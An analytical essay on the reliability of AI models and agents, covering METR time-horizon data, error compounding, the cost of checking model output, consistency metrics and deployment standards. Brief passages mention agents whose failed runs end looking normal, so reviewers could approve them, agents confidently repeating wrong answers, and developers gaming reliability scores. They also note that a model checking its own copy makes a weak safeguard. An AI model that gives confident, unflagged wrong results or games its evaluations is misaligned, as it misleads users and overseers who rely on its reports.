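Progress seems slower on work that is hard to mark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included tasks that depend on judgement in its November update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, told MIT Technology Review that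 this didn't surprise him. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models some of its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

These results measure quality, not variation between runs, but they suggest where reliability will lag. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in maths and coding because a program can check the answers, and that it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Models are therefore improving fastest on tasks where one rare success is enough, because users can easily check the answer and try again.

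### How small errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through a hundred steps without a mistake, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. This difference in reliability would go unnoticed on a short question, but it determines whether a long job usually succeeds.

The calculation assumes that every step carries the same independent risk and that a single mistake ruins the job. Both assumptions make the estimate more pessimistic than it need be. Suppose the 1% error rate is an average over two equally common kinds of job, easy ones with errors on 0.1% of steps and hard ones with errors on 1.9%. The agent then completes 90% of the easy jobs and 15% of the hard ones, which is 53% overall instead of 37%.

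Recovery helps even more. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it completes 90% of hundred-step jobs. But agents don't always recover from their mistakes, as the conversation experiments showed.

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, which estimates how long a human expert takes to do a task and then tests whether an agent can do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. Task length here is a measure of difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR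 figures that a LessWrong user quotes in *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

Horizons have since grown so long that METR has trouble measuring them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough. In January, METR (2026) went from 14 to 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had measured human times for only five of them. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The November update adds much longer tasks.

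#### The half-life model

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule for METR's data. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, as measured in human working time, its success rate falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element. With a half-life of H, which is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

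S(t) = (1/2)^(t/H)

This is the hundred-step calculation with very small steps. An agent that is 99% reliable per step has a half-life of 69 steps.

With this rule, one horizon is enough to calculate all the others. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of about a third of H, and 0.99 gives a 99% horizon of about a seventieth of H. For GPT-5, that would be 44 minutes at 80% and 2 minutes at 99%.

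METR's 80% figure for GPT-5 is 25 minutes, a little over half of what the rule predicts. GPT-5 therefore fails on short tasks more often than a constant risk per minute would imply, given how well it does on long ones. (METR reads both horizons off a smooth curve fitted to the results, so some of the difference could come from the shape of the curve.)

A more direct test is to compare tasks of similar length. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. All six runs therefore had the same outcome on about two thirds of the tasks. If every task of that length carried the same risk of failure, as the simplest version of Ord's rule implies, that would happen on fewer than 7% of them.

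In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found another departure from Ord's rule. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, though difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Under Ord's rule, GPT-5 should succeed on 99% of 2-minute tasks and 86% of 30-minute tasks.

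So a task's length is only a rough guide to the risk of failure. Much of an agent's failure on long tasks comes from particular tasks it can't do, and less from the accumulated chance of a slip. That weakens the compounding premise as an explanation for these failures, though a third of GPT-5's two-hour tasks still depended on luck. Fewer slips or better recovery would make a real difference on those tasks.

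#### How long high reliability takes to arrive

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. But because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow the same trend. If they do, a model will eventually do almost every time what today's model does half the time, which is a serious objection to the claim that reliability won't come quickly enough.

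GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, a gap of roughly two and a half doublings. Newsroom America gives METR's doubling time as four months, while Cotra puts the longer trend at a little less than two doublings a year. At those rates, a model that succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks should arrive ten to eighteen months after one that succeeds on half of them. For 99%, Ord's rule gives a gap of six doublings, or two to three and a half years. The real wait could be longer, since the rule was already too optimistic at 80%.

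The trend looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. The horizons were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

A bigger doubt is whether the horizons apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they don't, using data that OpenAI and Google published on their models' work inside the two companies. Naam estimated METR-style 80% horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and found them 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models in September 2026, the same method gives 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.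 Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The comparison is imperfect because the long horizons are extrapolations and some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible. Still, errors in the human times might explain only a factor of 2.3, far less than 33. METR also warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic marking. If 12 minutes is even roughly right, agents will have to become much more reliable to work unattended for a day, regardless of the benchmark trend.

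### What users and application developers can repair

Companies that build products on a model can improve its results a lot without retraining it. Rewriting a conversation as one complete request recovered more than half of the performance that several models had lost, and changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on one benchmark from 42% to 78%. Laban and colleagues asked why a model should handle conversations well at all if surrounding software can turn each one into a single clean instruction. They answered that it should because the two repairs they tried recovered only part of the loss. Later repairs have done better, so that answer is weaker than it was in 2025.

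Application developers also know things that a model's builder doesn't, such as the company's refund rules and which records an agent should never touch. They can restrict an agent to the work it does well. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) makes a related point about Waymo's driverless taxis, which began with safety drivers in a defined area of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was usually sunny. The company expanded the service as the cars improved. By June 2026, the cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than people have on the same roads.

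Waymo, however, trained its own driving system and used the data from those first streets to train it further. A company that rents a language model can limit which tasks it uses the model for, but usually can't retrain it. Someone using a general chatbot doesn't even have that limit, since people ask it about anything.

Some faults are also hard to repair from outside the model because the surrounding software can't detect them. Skorburg cites a test in which tasks lacked information that a sensible employee would have asked for, and success rates collapsed because the agents didn't ask. An application can't easily detect that a detail is missing if its developer didn't anticipate the need for it. The model itself therefore needs to know when to ask, and the experiments with abstention suggest that training can improve this skill.

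The premise holds for faults of that kind and for people who use a model directly rather than through an application. In other cases, how the work should be split between the builder and its customers depends on cost. A builder pays once for training that helps every customer, while each customer pays separately for extra model calls.

### The cost of checking everything

Suppose an office has 100 letters to write. Staff take 20 minutes to write a letter by hand, or 5 minutes to check one written by a model. The model's writing time is negligible, a check finds every mistake, and staff rewrite the bad letters from scratch.

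| Assistant | Checking | Writing by hand | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 90% right, failures unpredictable | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| 95% right, failures unpredictable | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| 99% right, failures unpredictable | 500 | 20 | 520 |
| 90% right, failures known in advance | 0 | 200 | 200 |

When failures are unpredictable, checking for them takes more time than dealing with them. Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% saves 180 minutes, but knowing in advance which ten letters would be bad saves 500 minutes, even though the model still fails on all ten.

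Staff will stop checking the model's work only when they can safely trust it. If an uncaught error takes L minutes to put right and a check takes v minutes, skipping the check makes sense once the chance of an error falls below about v/L. Suppose a bad letter takes 50 hours to put right. Skipping a 5-minute check then makes sense only if fewer than one letter in 600 is wrong, an accuracy of 99.8%. If the error takes ten times as long to put right, the accuracy needed is 99.98%. These figures are roughly in the range of three to five nines that the Princeton group asks for.

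The table also supports the main objection to the premise. The unpredictable model that is right 90% of the time still saves the office nearly two thirds of its time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, and point out that coding assistants became widely used despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews each suggestion, which makes an inconsistent one "merely annoying, not dangerous". They want reliability requirements to rise with an agent's autonomy, so that an agent with a 90% success rate may make a useful assistant but can't run unattended.

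Review is less dependable than assumed in the table. Most of the failed runs Li and colleagues examined ended normally after the agent had tried to change a record, so a hurried reviewer could easily have approved them. Checking also takes more skill in some jobs than in others. Skorburg says an accountant who gets only 80% of a tax return right is worse than worthless, since the client has to find the other 20%.

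Skorburg also cites a benchmark of real tax work on which the best models scored 78% with a single try, but 29% when they had to succeed five times in a row. The 29% may have been calculated from the 78% average instead of by counting the tasks that models got right five times. It equals 78% raised to the fifth power, and a set of tasks can score that low only if all of them are equally difficult, which would be unusual.

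Human review also limits what companies can do with an agent. Skorburg summarises a survey of more than a hundred people who build agents. Of the deployed agents that could be measured, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and nearly half took fewer than five. Three quarters of the teams relied mainly on people to check the work. Teams chose short runs because they needed reliability. An agent with a 1% error rate per step completes ten steps without a mistake 90% of the time, so short runs work, but a person has to come back every few minutes.

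Human review therefore makes moderate reliability acceptable, but the review takes time. The premise is strongest where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, and where one missed error does a lot of damage.

### Repeating the same mistake

Even if all five premises held, builders who accepted the conclusion could aim at the wrong target. *Consistency Amplifies* (March 2026) describes how making an agent more consistent can also make it repeat the same mistake every time.

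*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents were generally more accurate on tasks where they behaved consistently. When an agent used no more than two different sequences of actions across repeated runs of a task, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when it used four or more.

On hard tasks the relationship reversed. The study found 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently, and the marking program scored 52 of them as wrong. The study classified about 70% of those 52 as genuine mistakes that the agent had confidently committed to, or roughly six in ten of all the consistent cases. A user who ran such a task several times and trusted the agreement between runs would be misled more often than not.

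This is a good reason not to reward agreement between runs by itself. It isn't a reason to avoid rewarding success on every run, because an agent that repeats a mistake scores zero on that measure. A repeated mistake can be easier for builders to fix, since they can reproduce it and check whether a change works. It is worse for users, because asking again produces the same mistake and so doesn't alert them to it.

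### Work that needs variety

Rabanser and colleagues concede that a creative writing assistant that wrote the same story every time "would be terrible at its job", and that the same goes for a brainstorming tool. They answer that reliability scores don't need to be maximized everywhere, and that a company can ignore the ones that conflict with its purpose. Someone testing software wants identical inputs to give identical outputs, while someone looking for ideas can raise the temperature for more variety.

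Much of the conflict disappears once variety is separated from error. A writer who asks for ten titles wants them all to be different, but also to suit the book and fit the length limit. A model could vary its titles freely and meet those requirements every time. The writer needs consistent quality, but the consistency metrics that compare an agent's actions from run to run don't measure it.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that training for consistency may conflict with the exploration a model needs to find new strategies. Yue and colleagues had already found that ordinary reinforcement learning could make models lose some of their rare successes, even though it improved their first tries. For a mathematician with a proof checker, a rare success on an unsolved problem may be worth more than any number of dependable answers to easier ones.

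One way round this, which Rabanser and colleagues suggest speculatively, is to build agents that try many strategies during development and then follow one consistent plan in deployment. A builder could also offer a varied model for research and a steadier one for everything else. Both options cost extra, and a company that sells one model for every purpose still has to choose how varied or consistent to make it.

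### The form of the conclusion that survives

The claim that builders should put reliability first in every model is too strong. OpenAI's mathematics results and the value of variety in writing and research are enough to refute it.

Builders should make correct results on every run a primary target for any model that will give people a single answer they can't easily check, or that will act before anyone reviews its work. This includes most chatbots at their default settings and nearly all unattended agents. The case is stronger when tasks are longer and when missed errors do more harm. The target has to be correctness across repeated runs and reworded requests, because rewarding agreement alone would also reward repeated mistakes. Where a program or an expert can quickly recognise a good answer, builders can reasonably keep peak performance as the main aim.

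The argument leaves open how much peak performance a builder should give up for reliability. If gains in capability keep improving reliability on their own, after a delay of a few years, extra training for reliability mainly brings those improvements forward. People who already depend on a single answer from today's models would benefit most.

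## Criteria for a reliable assistant

A builder who trains for reliability has to decide how reliable is reliable enough. Laban and colleagues propose an answer for conversations. In their view, a reliable model should:

1. have similar aptitude whether a task arrives in one message or over several turns
2. have an unreliability (U) below 15 over several turns
3. do both at a temperature of 1.0, the default in their experiment.

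### The reasons for the criteria

People should be able to get equally good answers whether they reveal details gradually or write everything out first. The aptitude criterion also rules out reducing U, the gap between a model's good and bad runs, by making the good runs worse. But the criterion doesn't define "similar" numerically. Aptitude fell by 16% on average in the experiment, which Laban and colleagues call a minor loss, so some of their models may already have met the criterion.

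The limit on U is meant to protect ordinary users, who get one run and can't pick a good one from several. Laban and colleagues argue that randomness degrades the answers these users see.

The temperature criterion prevents a builder from meeting the other two by turning down the randomness. A model that meets them at a temperature of 1.0 does so despite the normal variation in its outputs. This rule is sensible for comparing models but harder to justify for a finished product, because customers would be just as well off if a company got U below 15 by running its assistant at 0.5.

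The simulated user's temperature also affects unreliability (U). With GPT-4o-mini at temperature 1.0, U was 49.8 when the user was also at 1.0 and 38.5 when the user was at 0. Part of the unreliability in these conversations therefore came from variation in the user's messages. A test of the criteria has to fix how the user behaves, and Laban and colleagues' three conditions don't.

### What a U below 15 requires

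With ten runs, the 90th percentile falls between the two highest scores and the 10th between the two lowest, so a program has to interpolate. The usual method sets the 90th percentile at the second-highest score plus a tenth of the gap to the highest, and the 10th at the second-lowest score minus a tenth of the gap to the lowest. On a pass-or-fail instruction, U is then 0 for zero or ten successes, 10 for one or nine, and 100 for two to eight.

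That calculation assumes that Laban and colleagues used the usual method, which interpolates, and their results fit that assumption. In their temperature test, they averaged U over 40 instructions, and every figure they give is a multiple of 0.25, allowing for rounding. Averaging 40 values that are each 0, 10 or 100 would produce such multiples. Without interpolation, each value would be 0 or 100, and the averages would be multiples of 2.5. Checking the code that Microsoft hosts could confirm the method.

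If a model had the same success rate on every instruction, these would be its expected results:

| Success rate per run | U over ten runs | Instructions passed ten times out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 65 | 11% |
| 90% | 30 | 35% |
| 94% | 15 | 54% |
| 95% | 12 | 60% |
| 99% | 1 | 90% |

U drops below 15 at a success rate of about 94%, where roughly one conversation in 17 still fails. This threshold is demanding for the models in the experiment, but someone who has several such conversations a day would run into a failure every few days.

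The result also depends on the number of runs, which the criteria don't specify. A model that succeeds on 93% of runs would have a U of about 19 with ten runs and about 10 with a hundred. U leaves out the worst tenth of runs, and this model's failures are more likely to fit within that tenth when there are more runs.

Real models' failures are less evenly spread, so a model can also get a U below 15 if its results vary on only a few instructions. Suppose it passes 86 instructions out of 100 every time and has an even chance of passing each of the other 14. Its U is about 14 and its average is 93%. If it fails the 86 every time, its U is still about 14, but its average is 7%.

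### Where the number 15 comes from

Laban and colleagues don't explain why they set the threshold at 15. Four of the 15 models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a U below that when they got complete instructions in one message. To meet the threshold, a model must be about as steady in conversation as the steadiest models already were on single messages. That is a reasonable goal, but 10 or 20 would have been just as easy to defend.

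None of the 15 models came close to the threshold in conversation. The lowest U was 44, for Cohere's Command-A. SeDT, the method that labels a user's earlier messages, got two models to a U of about 23 on average. No published result discussed so far meets the threshold, but much of the later work reports average scores instead of U, so a current model might meet it without anyone having published the figure.

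### Difficult cases

A model that fails every task every time meets all three criteria, because its aptitude is 0 in both settings and so is its U. The imaginary Model A, which fails the same 40 tasks out of 100 every time, also has a U of 0. A developer could lower a model's U by testing it on tasks that are far too hard.

The criteria therefore need a minimum level of performance. A minimum average would work, but a minimum 10th percentile score is neater. Requiring that score to be at least 85 would exclude a model that always fails and also keep U to 15 or less, since no run can score above 100. The minimum would have to differ between kinds of task. Even with complete instructions, the best model averaged only 54.8 on table captions, because the scoring compares the wording with a reference caption.

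A model that asks for missing details should do well, because the simulated user answers its questions and a reply that only asks something doesn't count as an attempt. Models also tended to score higher in conversations where they waited longer before answering. But waiting may not be enough, since at best it gives the model the same information as a single list of all the details, and GPT-4o's U was 26 even with such a list.

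A model that never stops asking questions scores 0 in every conversation and so has a perfect U, but it fails the aptitude criterion because it does much better on complete instructions. However, none of the criteria limits the number of questions, so a model that checks every trivial detail before answering can score as well as one that asks only what it needs to know.

The scoring also doesn't penalize early guesses, because it counts only the best answer in each conversation. A model that says Jay needs three hours for his snowballs and corrects this to five in the next message gets full marks, even though a user who left after the first answer would have been misled. For a product, it would be better to score the first answer that a user could reasonably act on.

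The criteria also allow a model to be wrong in the same way every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the bare car-wash question wrong 20 times out of 20, which would give a U of 0. A minimum level of performance would rule out a model that makes many such mistakes, but a model that is right on 95% of questions could still give the same wrong answers to the other 5% with complete confidence. Detecting that requires a test of calibration or abstention, which the three criteria don't include.

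### Success on every repeat and variant

Humanity's First Exam counts a repeated mistake as a failure, just like an occasional one. Its main measure, family pass^4, requires all 16 answers across four similar questions to be right. This is much stricter than Laban and colleagues' threshold of a U below 15. A model that was right on 94% of runs of every question would roughly meet that threshold, but its family pass^4 would be about 37%.

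Kelly and colleagues expect perfect consistency on elementary tasks but don't set a minimum score for deployment. People don't reach perfection either. Human testers missed some of the final seed questions, and they attribute all of those misses to the testers rather than the questions. The better argument for such a strict standard is that a program may repeat a simple task thousands of times with nobody watching.

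The exam also covers only single messages, so a model could score 100% and still lose track over a conversation of several messages. A builder of a chat assistant needs to test the model on both single messages and longer conversations.

### Minimum standards before deployment

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a sandboxed pilot, where it can't affect real systems, to live use. They compare this to aircraft certification. The requirements would rise with the agent's autonomy and vary with its job. A customer-service agent might need minimum scores for consistency and predictability, while a coding agent might face stricter rules about destructive operations.

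They don't give any numbers, understandably, because the right level depends on how much harm a failure would do. But this leaves the decision to organisations that may be eager to deploy. They also warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults, or use a good score to justify deploying an agent too early. A minimum for consistency alone would have the same loophole as U, so it has to come with a minimum for accuracy.

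Safety standards in other industries set numerical limits on failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for industrial safety systems. For equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown system, SIL 4 requires an average chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 each time the equipment is needed. If an agent completes n independent runs without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 such runs, and showing a rate below the SIL 4 limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

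Those runs also have to resemble the real work, and Pan and colleagues warn that a change of model or tools can make the evidence outdated. A company that updates its agent every month could hardly repeat 30,000 runs each time, so it would have to limit harm in other ways, such as restricting what the agent can do.

### The legal requirement in the EU

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that they achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use will also have to state how accurate the system is.

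The article doesn't define an "appropriate" level or require repeated runs. The reference to the lifecycle suggests it is mainly meant to prevent performance from getting worse over time. A system that was right 80% of the time in both its first and fifth years would arguably comply, even if nobody could predict which answers would be wrong. Technical standards under the Act could add a test of variation between runs. Without one, the duty may do little about the problem that Laban and colleagues describe.

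The duty doesn't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation gave providers of stand-alone high-risk systems 16 more months, until 2 December 2027. For other high-risk systems, mainly AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

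The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the reform's changes are more cosmetic than real and mostly gave Brussels more time.

An ordinary chat assistant generally isn't a high-risk system, so Article 15 won't cover it even in 2028. The Act's transparency rules apply to chatbots, and Mills notes that they took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026. A company must tell people in the EU that they are talking to an AI, but the Act doesn't require the AI to answer the same question consistently.

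### Which criteria suit which job

For a general chat assistant, Laban and colleagues' criteria are a good starting point if the builder adds a minimum 10th percentile score for each kind of task. The tests should use the product's default settings, since few people change them, and should penalize the assistant for asking unnecessary questions. A 94% success rate may be acceptable for a complicated request when the user can see that something is wrong and try again. It is too low for simple questions, where people have little reason to check the answer, so family pass^4 is a better measure for those.

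For a medical adviser, limiting wrong answers matters more than limiting variation, because a patient who gets the same bad advice twice is more likely to believe it. The adviser should also be credited for admitting that it doesn't know. Pan and colleagues call a system's behaviour reliable when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person. But an adviser that referred every case would then look perfect, so a hospital would have to set two limits together, and might require that at most 1% of the answers given are wrong and that the adviser answers at least 70% of questions. Out of 1,000 questions, the adviser could then refer up to 300 and, if it answered the other 700, get up to seven wrong.

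Pan and colleagues would go further and count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid. This makes sense in medicine, since an adviser that reaches the right diagnosis for a bad reason may well misdiagnose the next patient. Grading would take longer, though, because doctors would have to read the reasoning as well as the answers.

Nobody is watching an unattended agent to notice a bad run, so the main requirement is a high pass^k on the tasks it will actually do, including when requests are reworded or tools fail. Serious violations need a separate limit that applies however good the agent's average is. Whether the agent takes the same steps each time matters much less, unless someone has to audit its work.

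Testing can't rule out rare disasters, so the agent's permissions matter as much as its scores. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying its work as carefully as a junior operator's, with a list of permitted tools, forbidden actions and conditions for stopping to ask for help. Separate software should enforce those limits so that the agent can't override them. Checking the agent with a second copy of the same model is a weaker safeguard, because copies tend to fail on the same cases. If an agent and its checker each miss 1% of errors, together they miss one in 10,000 only if their mistakes are independent.

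A brainstorming tool needs variety, and a limit on U allows it. U compares scores, not wording, so a tool can give completely different ideas on each run and still have a low U if the ideas are equally good. The temperature criterion is most useful here, because turning the temperature down would remove the variety that people want. Ideas are hard to score, however, and a U below 15 means little for creative work until someone can score it dependably. A builder can at least check that every idea meets the user's stated requirements, and judge the tool by the best few ideas on each list, since the user will throw away the rest.
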